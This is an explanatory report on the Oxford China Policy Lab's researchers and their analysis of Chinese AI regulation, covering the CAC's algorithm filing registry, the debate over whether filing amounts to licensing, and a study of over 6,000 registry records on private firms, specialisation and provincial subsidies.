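# The Oxford China Policy Lab's research on how China governs AI

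## The Oxford China Policy Lab and the Chinese rules it studies

The Oxford China Policy Lab (OCPL) is a group of researchers at the University of Oxford who study China and its rivalry with the United States. The lab says it aims to produce policy research that reduces the global risks of that rivalry, with a particular focus on artificial intelligence. Several people connected with the lab have written about how the Chinese state regulates AI. China has a series of narrow rules, each for one kind of technology, rather than a general AI law. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, led the drafting of most of these rules. It also runs a registry in which companies must enter many of the algorithms and models they offer to the public.

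### The lab, its people and its money

Kayla Blomquist and Scott Singer co-founded OCPL. Blomquist, its director, worked on emerging technologies and human rights as a diplomat in the US Mission to China, then went on to doctoral research at the Oxford Internet Institute. Singer has a doctorate in international relations from Oxford and is a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, where he co-directs the China AI Initiative. He was also lead writer of a California report on policy for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The report informed SB 53, a 2025 state law on such models.

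Singer's current role at the lab is less clear. The university's politics department, Oxford DPIR, once listed him as co-director alongside Blomquist. Just Security's *Scott Singer*, an author page from before he finished his doctorate, also describes him as directing the lab. The Carnegie Endowment's more recent page, *Scott Singer*, describes him as a co-founder and mentions no current role at the lab.

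The lab first worked out of the Balliol Interdisciplinary Institute, part of one of Oxford's colleges. The Oxford Policy Engagement Network, which tries to bring academics and policymakers together, paid for one early project. A larger sum came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI. The grant page, Future of Life Institute's *Oxford China Policy Lab* (2023), dated 6 December 2023, lists $252,000 for general support, which the lab can spend as it chooses. The institute also includes Blomquist in its "Class of 2025", according to Future of Life Institute's *Kayla Blomquist*. The institute has strong views on how dangerous AI is, which is useful context for what OCPL researchers write about AI safety in China. The grant description calls the lab non-partisan and does not require it to take any position.

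Much of the lab's work is aimed at officials. In the project that the Oxford network funded, Blomquist, Singer and the China analyst Sam Hogg submitted evidence arguing that the British government knew too little about China. They recommended better Mandarin teaching, fuller use of existing policies such as export controls, and a cross-departmental "China House". Hogg later became the lab's Head of Policy Engagement and signed its September 2025 newsletter, *How the UK can compete in AI, changing seasons & more*. He wrote that colleagues had briefed dozens of diplomats, officials and leaders in several countries over the previous year. Blomquist and Hogg had also given evidence to a House of Commons committee on Britain's approach to AI, and *The Economist* had printed a letter from them. The lab has also held seminars in Oxford, including one on China's nuclear strategy that OxTalks lists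 for May 2024. It trains newcomers through a three-month, part-time scheme for Oxford graduate students and researchers, which *Fellowship, Oxford China Policy Lab* advertised for 2026.

OCPL publishes its newsletter and some policy pieces under its own name, but most of the research on Chinese AI rules has appeared in other outlets, and its connection to the lab varies. Some authors list OCPL as their affiliation when they write for these outlets. For example, Zilan Qian analysed more than 6,000 registry filings in *China's AI Landscape*, an article for ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. Qian signed the article as a programme associate at OCPL and thanked Blomquist for reviewing it, but the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism funded the work.

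The founders also write for other employers. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), published by Carnegie, examines the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of institutions that acts as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. The paper belongs only loosely with OCPL's research, though the lab defines its work broadly, and its newsletter listed a different Carnegie commentary by Singer among the lab's own news.

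That list of news opens with a disclaimer that the research and analysis of OCPL experts "are their own and do not reflect ...". The conclusions of Qian and of the Carnegie paper's three authors are therefore their own, not positions of the lab.

### Three rules for three technologies

These researchers study administrative measures, which regulators can issue without a vote in the national legislature. The measures are based on three general laws, on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. Those laws already apply to any AI system that handles personal or otherwise important data.

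The first of the AI rules took effect in March 2022. It binds companies that run recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses or ranks what a user sees in a news feed or a video app. Online platforms had widely adopted such software by the late 2010s. According to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*, a lawyers' guide, the main worry was that algorithms could manipulate opinion and behaviour while outsiders could neither see how they did it nor hold the companies to account. The rule requires companies to be more open about their algorithms, let users opt out of personalised recommendations, and give extra protection to minors, the elderly, consumers and platform workers.

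The rule also addressed concerns about workers, which had little to do with opinion. Delivery platforms in China use algorithms to dispatch their drivers, and this led to dangerous working conditions. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) describes these conditions as a hot-button social issue that the rule sought to address. Other provisions dealt with monopolistic behaviour by the platforms.

The 2022 rule also introduced a test that later rules reuse. If a service has "public opinion characteristics" or "social mobilization capabilities", meaning it could sway what people think or get them to act together, its provider must file the algorithm with the CAC for entry in the registry (in Chinese, *bei'an*). A security assessment goes with the filing and reviews the service's risks, chiefly those of its content.

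The second rule, in force since January 2023, covers deep synthesis, the Chinese legal term for using algorithms to generate or alter text, images, audio or video, including deepfakes. Cheap voice cloning and face swapping had raised fears of fraud, impersonation and disinformation. The rule covers more of the supply chain than the one on recommendation algorithms, because it gives duties to the companies that supply the technology and the people who use it, as well as to service providers. Providers must verify users' real names and manage what the service produces.

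According to the Carnegie Endowment's (2024) summary of the rule, they must also watermark AI-generated content and make sure that it neither violates anyone's "likeness rights" nor harms the "nation's image". The likeness requirement protects private people whose faces turn up in fake videos, while the clause on the nation's image protects the state.

China's government drafted rules on generative AI within months of ChatGPT's release and, as DigiChina's *Forum* (2023) recounts, revised them significantly before they took effect on 15 August 2023. The final rules, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, apply to anyone who offers such a service to the public in China. Regulators worried that chatbots and image generators would produce unlawful or discriminatory content, leak personal information and spread false claims faster than earlier tools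 could. Providers must use lawfully obtained training data, prevent discriminatory or illegal output, and run a procedure through which users can complain and have errors corrected. The rules also include safeguards for minors and require services that meet the public-opinion test to file.

The Interim Measures do not apply to research and development that the public cannot access. A company that keeps a model in-house, however powerful the model is, therefore has no duties under them until it offers the model as a service to the Chinese public. This is probably the most important limit in the text for anyone who hopes the rules might one day help contain the dangers of frontier AI.

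### Why China wrote separate rules

Chinese regulators took up one technology at a time, a method that Legal 500 describes as "small-incision" legislation, whereas the European Union put most of its AI rules into a single act. The main attraction of the Chinese method is speed, because a regulator can respond to a current problem such as deepfakes with a specific measure and rely on existing data and cybersecurity statutes for the general principles. Asia Society's *China’s Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* calls the rules "targeted and problem-driven" and treats the three rules together as a working substitute for the general AI law that China lacks.

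The way the rules came about fits this account. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Xi Jinping and other leaders sometimes give broad guidance on priorities but have not been the main figures in shaping the AI rules. China's separate rules are more likely to have come from officials responding to particular problems as they arose than from a leadership plan, which might well have produced a single statute.

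The separate rules are connected, however. The deep synthesis rule amended the registry that the recommendation rule had created, and the Interim Measures refer providers back to the recommendation rule for their filing duties. An app that answers questions and also makes pictures can fall under two or three of the rules at once. This approach means a company has to read several documents to learn its obligations, but it let the CAC extend an existing system each time a new technology appeared instead of building another.

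### What has joined them since

The CAC and other agencies have kept adding rules in the same way. Since September 2025, AI-generated content must carry a visible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata, and platforms that distribute the content must check for the hidden label. A trial measure in force since March 2026 requires organisations to set up internal ethics committees to review their AI work. Some projects, including highly autonomous AI in safety-critical settings, may also need review by outside experts. The measure covers more than content, which the first three rules hardly do, and Legal 500 lists loss of human control over safety-critical applications among the concerns behind it. The CAC has also stepped up enforcement, beginning a nationwide campaign in April 2026 whose targets include companies that had failed to make required filings or label their output.

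The newest rules cover AI companions. The CAC and four other agencies issued them, according to Morrison Foerster, and they took effect on 15 July 2026. They apply to services that imitate a human personality and have a continuing emotional relationship with the user, but not to customer service bots, study aids or work assistants. Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services*, which translates the text, identifies the ban on offering minors virtual partners or relatives as the sharpest red line. Children under fourteen need a guardian's consent for any other service of this kind.

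Several duties apply whatever the user's age. Providers must make it easy to leave a conversation and remind anyone who has been talking for more than two hours how long they have spent. If a user clearly expresses an intention to commit suicide, the provider must step in and promptly contact a guardian or emergency contact. Providers may not use sensitive personal information from these conversations to train models unless the user separately consents or another law allows it. They must carry out a security assessment at launch, and again if the service passes one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.

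The agencies softened some points after consulting the public on a draft. They dropped a ban on virtual relatives for elderly users and a requirement that a human take over the conversation in extreme cases. The filing process is unchanged because the new measure refers providers to the 2022 rule on recommendation algorithms.

It is still unclear whether China will pass a general AI law. The State Council, China's cabinet, announced in 2023 that it would work towards one. The National People's Congress, the legislature, put AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but no official draft has appeared. Scholars have written their own drafts, which have no legal force. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences led the drafting of a model law that would create a dedicated AI regulator and require licences for high-risk activities. A draft from the China University of Political Science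 and Law puts more weight on liability and on the governance of advanced systems.

Chinese officials have spoken more firmly about AI legislation during 2026. In the spring the justice minister, He Rong, promised faster research into it. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official at the national planning agency, went further, saying that China would speed up work on a "basic, comprehensive" AI law, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). Wang also promised quicker legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI. If the government follows that plan, a general law would probably sit above the separate rules and leave many of them in place.

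## How AI services are filed with the regulator, and whether filing is a licence

The CAC can already enforce the separate rules through the registry, whatever happens to the general law. In her ChinaTalk article, Qian announces a full explainer of how the registry developed, what content regulators want to censor and how they assess AI services, but no published copy is easy to find. Her article, the legal texts and other researchers' interviews with Chinese lawyers still describe the procedure in fairly close detail. Researchers disagree about whether the CAC merely keeps a record of AI services or decides which ones may launch.

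### The duty to file

The idea of an algorithm registry is older than the AI rules. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment, traces the earliest public call for one to 2016. A student had died after a bogus medical treatment he found through an advert on Baidu, the Chinese search engine, and the legal scholar Liu Deliang argued that without a registry nobody outside the company could tell whether it had tampered with search results for money. When the CAC later consulted experts on recommendation algorithms, one pointed to New York City's directory, which lists the algorithms used by the city's own agencies, whereas China's registry covers private companies.

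Article 24 of the 2022 recommendation rule created the duty to file. Within ten working days of launching a service that meets the public-opinion test, a provider must report its name, the service's form and field, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text it proposes to make public. Article 27 separately requires a security assessment. Bit Wise, a pseudonymous ChinaTalk contributor, writes in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* that a deadline after launch suggests the drafters had a simple registration in mind. Bit Wise interviewed several lawyers who had taken AI companies through the process.

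The deep synthesis rule applied these requirements to technology suppliers as well, so one model can have two filings. Baidu filed its ERNIE model once as a service provider, for its consumer app and website, and once as technical support, for its products for business clients. Article 17 of the Interim Measures then applied the same duties to generative AI, so the written requirements changed very little.

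### What the public-opinion test leaves out

Articles 17 and 24 use the phrase "public opinion properties" without defining it. A 2018 regulation on internet services relied on the same test before the AI rules did. In practice it covers nearly any generative AI product that the public can use, including chatbots and image generators. Industry insiders told Bit Wise that officials read it broadly and sometimes apply it to products intended only for business customers.

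The test excludes in-house tools and non-public research, including military work. According to Qian, it also excludes services that operate only overseas. A Chinese company could therefore sell a very capable model abroad without filing it at home.

In May 2024, during the filing system's first year, the Chinese technology outlet 36kr counted 305 models, of which only about 45% had completed a filing. Regulators had not necessarily rejected the rest. Academic institutions had built 60 of the 305, for example, and may never have planned to put them online.

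### How a chatbot gets through

A company that has trained its own model and wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public usually begins with the ordinary algorithm filing, which is largely a formality. In *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, Sheehan and Du (2022) worked out from the registry's user manual what a company has to disclose. It must name each dataset used for training and its source, say whether the algorithm takes in biometric or other personal information, and upload its security self-assessment. It does not appear to hand over the algorithm or the code.

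Because the start-up's product is a public chatbot, a second and much harder filing follows. Chinese lawyers call this the "large model" filing, although regulators do not use the term and Article 17 does not mention a separate procedure. The company has to submit several attachments:

- a security self-assessment report;
- the service agreement for the model;
- its rules for labelling data;
- a list of blocked keywords; and
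- the questions it used to test the model.

TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, explained how to prepare much of this in a technical document in February 2024, and a draft national standard followed in May. *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, by Bit Wise, goes through the draft in detail. The draft listed 31 risks in five categories, and the start-up would have to check for them in its training data, users' inputs and the chatbot's answers.

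The company checks the chatbot's answers with two sets of test questions. The first covers all 31 risks and tests whether the chatbot responds acceptably. The second contains questions that the chatbot should refuse, and the draft required it to refuse more than 95% of them. The company updates both sets every month as censorship instructions change. It can hire an agency to run the tests, but industry insiders say almost every company runs them itself.

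Provincial offices of the CAC often ask for more than the published figures require, according to NetEase, a Chinese technology company that sells compliance services. The draft called for 2,000 test questions, but NetEase recommended 5,000 to 10,000 and a refusal rate of at least 97%.

The start-up then gives its provincial CAC office test accounts so that officials can try the chatbot before launch. If they dislike its answers, the company adjusts the model and officials test it again, sometimes over several rounds. Lawyers interviewed for Bit Wise disagreed about who does the testing. Some said provincial offices run their own tests, while others said the offices only forward documents to Beijing. Some also said the CAC had outsourced tests to other institutions, which they did not name.

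When the central Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) accepts the filing, the service joins the public list. The CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice of 20 November, requires services already online to show the model's name and filing number in a prominent place or on the product page. Qian estimates that the whole process takes two to five months for a newly developed model, though individual cases vary considerably.

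The public learns far less from these filings than the regulator does. When the CAC released its first algorithm filings in 2022, the entry for the "hot search" list on Weibo, a social media platform, gave a formula that combined the popularity of searches, discussion and sharing with an "interaction rate coefficient". Sheehan and Du observe that an outsider could more or less have guessed the formula.

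### A lighter procedure for apps

Many companies do not train their own model. If the start-up instead built a homework app that called another company's filed model, it would only need to register the app with the local CAC office. Qian estimates that registration takes two to three months. Registrations now outnumber full filings. In September and October 2026, local offices registered 224 apps or functions, while 133 services completed a filing with the central CAC.

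The boundary between the procedures is less clear for open models, which anyone can download and run. Qian puts companies that install an open model unchanged in the same group as those that call a model remotely. AppInChina's *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration*, a vendor's guide, advises that a company will more likely need the full filing if it runs an open model independently for the public, fine-tunes a model, or uses a foreign model that nobody has filed in China.

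### Registration or licence?

Chinese authorities keep filing systems for many things, from construction projects to the colour of each car. These systems normally just create a record, and the government explicitly distinguishes them from licences. Sheehan argues that the algorithm registry became more than a record in 2023, once generative AI arrived. Regulators accepted a filing only once they were satisfied that the model was safe and secure, which made the process "more like a licensing regime than a simple registration process".

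By contrast, the legal scholar Angela Zhang writes in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that since late 2023 many companies have been "merely required to register" their security assessments with local CAC offices rather than obtain a licence before launch. She treats this change as part of a wider effort to help the industry grow.

The two scholars disagree less than these passages suggest. Zhang also describes the assessment required by the Interim Measures as a licensing requirement, and says that the CAC granted "licenses" to 11 companies two weeks after the measures took effect. She cites lawyers who found the new assessment notably stricter and slower than earlier ones for online services. She claims that this licensing system became looser, and bases that claim on interviews with lawyers and legal scholars in Hong Kong in December 2023.

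Bit Wise's later interviews, from April to June 2024, go into much more detail about the procedure. They support Sheehan on the main point, because officials could test a public chatbot before launch and keep it offline until they approved of its answers. They may also explain what Zhang heard, since a lawyer describing the ordinary algorithm filing, or an app that calls a filed model, could fairly say that the company only had to register. But the procedure for apps may not have existed yet when Zhang's interviewees spoke.

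Bit Wise's evidence has limits too. The lawyers are anonymous, Sheehan commented on a draft of the article, and Bit Wise warns that the procedure could differ between companies or change within three months. Still, a process that lets the regulator repeatedly send a product back before launch seems like more than registration. Filing is probably best understood as a licence in practice for a company offering its own model to the public, while "registration" is more accurate for an app built on a filed model.

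The system lacks some features of a formal licence. One lawyer said a company cannot really "fail", because it can always change its model and try again. The CAC publishes only successful filings, so nobody outside government knows how many services have been stuck revising and reapplying, or for how long. Bit Wise suggests that some companies may respond by selling to businesses, or by launching abroad while they wait.

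### What the assessment checks

The CAC could use its power to hold back a chatbot for many purposes, but regulators have mainly used it to control content. In the May 2024 draft, the first risk category covered politically sensitive material, such as content that undermines national unity, and the second covered discrimination. The blocked keywords and the questions a chatbot must refuse dealt only with these two categories.

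Developers also had to check their training data for personal information and possible breaches of intellectual property, and keep records of where they obtained it. Several lawyers doubted that officials could enforce the record-keeping. An anonymous technology worker in Beijing argued that companies could use forbidden data and conceal it.

The draft did not require red-teaming, in which testers try to trick a model into misbehaving. A chatbot could in principle refuse a direct question about the Tiananmen protests, answer a disguised version of it, and still pass. Commercial Chinese chatbots are harder to fool than the draft required, partly because companies also monitor conversations after launch, and a separate standard deals with adversarial attacks.

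In its February document, TC260 told developers to pay attention to long-term risks, including models that deceive people, copy themselves or help to make biological and chemical weapons, but did not explain how to test for them. The May draft dropped the reference to these risks. Zhang criticises the assessments for concentrating on information control and neglecting other aspects of AI safety.

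According to Qian's article, the registry gives regulators and researchers an unusually complete view of who offers AI to the Chinese public. Its serious weakness is that it records families of models rather than versions, so DeepSeek's V3 and its later reasoning model R1 share one entry. Under the May draft, companies were to repeat the security assessment after "important" updates, but the draft didn't define which updates counted. In September and October 2026 the CAC recorded a change to only one existing filing. Companies release new versions often, so most updates evidently leave no trace in the public record.

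It is also unclear how much technical expertise CAC officials have. When the registry was new, staff from ByteDance, which owns the video app Douyin, had to use metaphors and simplified language to explain their algorithms to them. The officials have had several years of practice since then, and judging whether a chatbot's answers are politically acceptable is much closer to their traditional work than judging whether a model is dangerous.

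### Why the rules tighten and loosen

Zhang and Sheehan both described a system that changed quickly. Singer and Sheehan (2025) try to explain such changes in a later Carnegie paper, *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*. They argue that Chinese leaders tighten control when they feel technologically strong and relax it when they feel behind or need growth, and they divide policy since 2017 into four eras.

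| Era | Leaders' view of Chinese AI | Economy | Approach to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go-Go, 2017 to early 2020 | Still catching up | Steady growth of around 6.5% | Heavy investment, few rules |
| Crackdown, 2020 to late 2022 | Largely level with the United States | 2.3% growth in 2020, 8.4% in 2021 | Rules on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis |
| Catch-Up, late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind again after ChatGPT | 3.1% growth in 2022, high youth unemployment | Softer rules on generative AI |
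| Crossroads, from early 2025 | Confident again after DeepSeek-R1 | Weak | Signs of tighter control, direction uncertain |

The Interim Measures are the strongest evidence for the theory. In April 2023 the CAC published a strict draft that held providers responsible for the truth and accuracy of training data and output, which no chatbot developer could guarantee. Scholars criticised the draft in public, and Baidu and other companies lobbied against it. By July the CAC had replaced this requirement with a duty to take effective steps, exempted services that the public cannot use, and dropped a three-month deadline for retraining models that produced illegal content. The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, signed the final text second, after the CAC, which Singer and Sheehan think reflects its growing influence.

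The timing fits this explanation less well, because the strict draft appeared five months after ChatGPT's release, when leaders already knew that Chinese companies were behind and the economy was struggling. The CAC seems to have followed its usual habits at first and changed course only after others objected. The draft was also unworkable, so regulators might have had to soften it even if the economy had been strong.

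The Go-Go era also fits poorly with Singer and Sheehan's claim that, when DeepSeek-R1 appeared, technological confidence and economic growth diverged for the first time since 2017. By their own account, the economy grew steadily in the Go-Go years while leaders thought China was behind in AI. Policy was permissive then, which suggests that confidence in the technology may matter more than growth.

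Regulators can also become more lenient as their confidence grows. The CAC accepted 238 generative AI services in 2024, up from 64 in 2023, though the Interim Measures applied for only the last four and a half months of 2023, so these figures overstate the increase. Singer and Sheehan link the rise to the CAC's growing trust that companies could control what their models produce. They add that a chatbot's mistake reaches one user, whereas a forbidden post on social media can reach millions.

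Filings have continued to speed up. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) counts 446 filings in 2025, or about 37 a month, and the CAC's totals imply about 50 a month for the first ten months of 2026. App registrations rose from roughly 28 a month to 52. More companies may have applied, so these figures do not measure strictness directly, but they are hard to reconcile with a general tightening of entry to the market.

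At the same time, the government added controls elsewhere. The rules on AI companions and the enforcement campaign against companies that had not filed both date from 2026. zh-ai-community's *China AI Policy*, an index of official documents, also lists a third version of the national AI safety framework in September and proposed changes to technology export controls in October. But it also lists a plan to promote AI in the software industry, and a May document on AI agents whose title includes both "standardized application" and "innovative development".

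Singer and Sheehan expected roughly this mixture from a confident government with a weak economy. But this is weak evidence for their theory, because they described the current era as hard to predict, and almost any combination of measures would fit. More specifically, regulators in 2026 added duties for particular uses while letting more services through the registry.

Regulators may soon make that distinction more systematic. In 2024 a lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was struggling with the number of filings and was considering a full review for high-risk models only. According to China Briefing, regulators are now working on a method for sorting AI applications by risk. If the CAC used that method to decide who needs the full filing, fewer companies would need what is in practice a licence, and the choice of risk categories would matter much more.

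## What more than 6,000 filings show about who builds AI in China

The CAC created its registry to control AI services, but it publishes the entries, so the registry is also a partial census of Chinese AI companies. Qian concluded from it that private companies lead China's AI development, that most leading developers specialise, and that local governments compete to attract them. She was testing a common account in which the government directs the whole country in a race against the United States towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. The Tarbell Center funded the study, and Qian says it left her editorially independent.

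### What the 6,000 records are

Qian combined two of the CAC's public lists, both updated to November 2025. One covers generative AI services. It includes models that a company trained or fine-tuned, which she counts as development, and apps that use another company's model unchanged, which she counts as deployment. The other covers deep synthesis algorithms, with entries for individual functions that generate text, images, audio or video. She left out recommendation algorithms because they do not generate content.

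Each record contains little information. According to Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek*, which analysed the same two lists as they stood in April 2025, a record gives a registration number, an approval date, the names of the tool and its owner, the province, and sometimes a very brief description. It also shows whether the tool is for businesses or consumers, but not the model's size, cost, quality or number of users. Researchers have to work out whether the state has a stake in the owner and which industry the tool serves. Trivium used DeepSeek's model to sort the tools by industry and then checked a sample of 500.

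Qian's list of generative AI services builds partly on Trivium's work, so agreement between the two studies is weaker confirmation than agreement between two independent counts.

Her total of more than 6,000 is also far higher than the totals the CAC announces.

| Count | Up to | What it covers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivium China | April 2025 | 505 generative AI records and 3,234 deep synthesis records | 3,739 |
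| Qian | November 2025 | Both lists | More than 6,000 |
| CAC totals in MLex | December 2025 | 748 filed services and 435 registered apps | 1,183 |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | October 2026 | 1,245 filed services and 955 registered apps | 2,200 |

Most of the difference comes from deep synthesis algorithms, which the CAC's generative AI totals leave out. Trivium estimated that the two lists together were growing by 250 to 300 records a month. At that pace they would have reached roughly 5,500 to 5,800 by November, so Qian's figure is plausible. But 6,000 records does not mean 6,000 models or companies, because the lists overlap somewhat and some companies have more than one record. Trivium estimated that about 2,000 companies accounted for its 3,739 records.

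The large total also makes the evidence look broader than it is. Qian's findings on ownership and geography come from the list of generative AI services, which had fewer than 1,200 entries at the end of 2025 by the CAC's count. Her finding on specialisation comes only from the deep synthesis filings of major developers.

App registrations have only recently pulled ahead of full filings. The two were nearly equal in July and August 2026, with 133 registrations and 124 filings, according to Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). Registrations then jumped in the autumn. This fits Qian's expectation that companies would put more effort into useful applications in 2026.

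### Private companies and the state

Private companies have led both development and deployment since 2023, and Qian sees no sign of this changing. They include technology groups such as Alibaba, companies from other industries such as the education business TAL, and a few foreign companies such as Tesla. State-owned companies file much less. Qian counts seven models from the IT group Inspur, five from China Telecom and three from China Mobile.

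Other public bodies mostly file narrow tools. For example, Tongji University's civil engineers built CivilGPT for their own discipline. Public hospitals had deployed five medical assistants, and state-controlled banks seven customer service assistants.

Trivium estimated the state's share at about 22% of records. It defined that share broadly, including companies in which a state fund holds a small stake, but counted Huawei and ByteDance as private, which some analysts would dispute. It also found 41 records for China Mobile, far more than the three models Qian counted, probably because Trivium included deep synthesis filings.

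Trivium agrees with Qian that most state-owned companies are not developing the most advanced models. PetroChina, for instance, needed help from China Mobile, Huawei and the speech technology company iFlytek to build its oil and gas model. State laboratories are more ambitious. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its affiliates had at least 30 records, and Pengcheng National Laboratory had filed a general model with 200 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training. Qian also notes that Shanghai AI Lab builds general-purpose models.

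The registry leaves out exempt military, research and in-house systems. The state probably has a larger role in some of these than in public chatbots, so their absence favours the finding that private companies lead. Qian acknowledges the gaps but does not estimate how much they affect the result.

The filings also don't show the subsidies, contracts or informal requests through which officials can influence what a private company builds. Qian describes an influx of developers in mid-2023 as "possibly state-coordinated". Her data are good evidence that state bodies do not build most of China's public AI, but much weaker evidence about whether the state steers the companies that do.

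The timing of filings is some evidence of commercial motives. Filings for new models surged about six months after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and filings for new apps about three months after. Given how long reviews take, companies seem to have hurried to match DeepSeek or use its model. Politics may also have contributed, since Premier Li Qiang urged state-owned companies in February 2025 to spend more on AI.

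### Do the leading developers specialise?

DeepSeek and Moonshot, another start-up, concentrate on general-purpose text models, and the founders of both have discussed AGI as a long-term goal. Qian found that this was a minority position among leading developers. Alibaba files many tools for online shopping, while Tencent focuses on entertainment. Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu all offer "virtual humans", computer-generated characters that can host livestreams. The start-up 01.AI has moved towards business services, mainly using DeepSeek's models instead of its own.

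Seven months earlier, Trivium had reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that companies were still competing over core technology and had not expanded much into particular industries. It classed more than half of all records as general-purpose or multimedia tools. The two analyses differ partly because Trivium treats generators of images, voices and video as core technology, whereas Qian treats them as a form of specialisation. General-purpose tools alone made up only a quarter of Trivium's records. Trivium also classified all the filings, while Qian looked at the leading developers.

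More seriously, neither study can measure how much effort a company puts into each product. If a company spent 900 million yuan on a general model and 10 million yuan on each of nine small tools, such as a meeting summariser and a shopping assistant, the registry would list ten products, nine of them specialised, although the general model took 91% of the money. If the company released five versions of the general model in a year, they would share one entry, as DeepSeek's V3 and R1 do.

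Real companies differ in much the same way. Trivium found only three records for DeepSeek but 66 for Alibaba and its affiliate Ant, including one for an algorithm that generates dance videos.

A count of general models can overstate how many companies build their own. Trivium found 971 records with "large model" in their names, but suspected that most were lightly fine-tuned copies of models from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Meta. Qian's development category also includes fine-tuned models, so it does not show how many companies can train an advanced model from scratch.

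Qian argues that the variety of products reflects a strategy of selling useful applications rather than racing to build the most capable models. The claim about selling applications is well supported, but companies such as Alibaba can sell shopping assistants and also compete at the frontier. They would compete mostly by releasing better versions of their models, which the registry does not show, and Qian herself writes that leading developers compete fiercely to do this. Chinese companies have since released several open models with more than a trillion parameters, according to CCTV News' *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人！最新报告发布* (2026), which summarises a report by the China Internet Network Information Center, a state body.

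### Five provinces and their subsidies

The province-level cities of Beijing and Shanghai and the provinces of Guangdong, Jiangsu and Zhejiang account for more than 80% of the models and apps in Qian's data. The top three account for more than 60%. Trivium had found nearly 80% in the same five places. Beijing alone had more than 200 filed models by January 2026, or 30% of the national total, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026).

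Local governments in these places pay companies to file. Qian reports that Xuhui District in Shanghai raised its reward from 2 million yuan in 2023 to 5 million yuan (about $715,000) in 2025. Dozens of cities in the five provinces offer between 500,000 and 5 million yuan per filing. Some also hand out vouchers for computing power. These vouchers continue under the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市经济信息化委关于组织2026年度上海市“模塑申城”工程相关补贴申报工作的通知* (2026), which lets companies apply for help with the cost of computing power, training data and the use of other companies' models.

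Qian argues that richer regions have the most filings because they can offer the highest subsidies. The pattern does not establish this, because the same regions also have the talent, universities and customers. In August 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, estimated that five provinces held over 80% of China's AI industry by size. Its five were the same as Qian's, except that it had Shandong instead of Jiangsu. If filings simply followed the industry, they would be concentrated in much the same places without any subsidies. Qian recognises that talent and economic strength matter too, but she cannot separate their effects from those of the subsidies with her data.

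A better test would compare how filings changed in Xuhui after it raised its rewards with how they changed in similar districts that didn't. The public record gives only the province, so a researcher would first have to find each company's address.

Qian also compares the rewards with the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, which she puts at less than $300,000, excluding computing costs. But DeepSeek's own paper on R1, published in *Nature* in September 2025, gives about $294,000 as an estimate of computing costs, and only for the extra training that turned V3's base model into R1. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 puts the cost of that model's final training run at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. Xuhui's top reward would therefore cover about 12% of the combined cost of the two stages. The $535,000 that Qian cites for MiniMax's M1 model also covers only a late stage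 of training.

This weakens the comparison, but the subsidies are not trivial. A reward of 5 million yuan could easily pay for fine-tuning an open model and getting it through the filing process, so it might well lead to more filings of that kind. It is much less likely to determine whether a company builds a frontier model.

Qian's warning about the numbers therefore seems right. Local governments pay companies to make filings and then cite those filings as proof of innovation, and she worries that this wastes money. Some people in China share that worry. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Elites Voice AI Skepticism* quotes a warning that duplicated projects could leave provinces with overcapacity and bad debts, and a *People's Daily* commentary urging each place to build on its own strengths.

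### The plan to spread AI through the economy

The central government is relying on these local governments for a much larger project, its "AI+" plan to spread AI through science, industry, consumption, welfare, government and international cooperation. The State Council (2025) published the plan in August 2025. The Chinese text says the "penetration rate" of smart devices, AI agents and similar applications should exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, but it does not explain how officials should calculate that rate. Press coverage often misreports the 2030 target as AI in 90% of the economy.

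In *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy*, Singer (2025) argued that the plan would probably fall short. Singer compared it with "Internet+", a campaign of the mid-2010s in which the central government set a direction and local governments and private investors supplied the money. In the second quarter of 2025, venture capital for Chinese AI start-ups was $4.7 billion, nearly 50% less than a year earlier, and many local governments were in debt. AI is also harder to introduce than mobile payments were. A hospital may need months or years to fit a model into its medical procedures and existing systems, and Singer doubted that investors would wait that long.

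Sheehan's *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?* raised similar doubts but also gave reasons for optimism. One is that the places where AI companies cluster on Qian's map, such as Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong, are generally in better financial health than other regions. They could work out how to use AI profitably, and private companies would then spread it elsewhere. Sheehan also cautioned against taking the targets too literally, because such plans work mainly as a signal to officials and businesses. Chongqing's government responded in December 2025 with faster targets of its own, above 70% by 2026 and above 80% by 2027.

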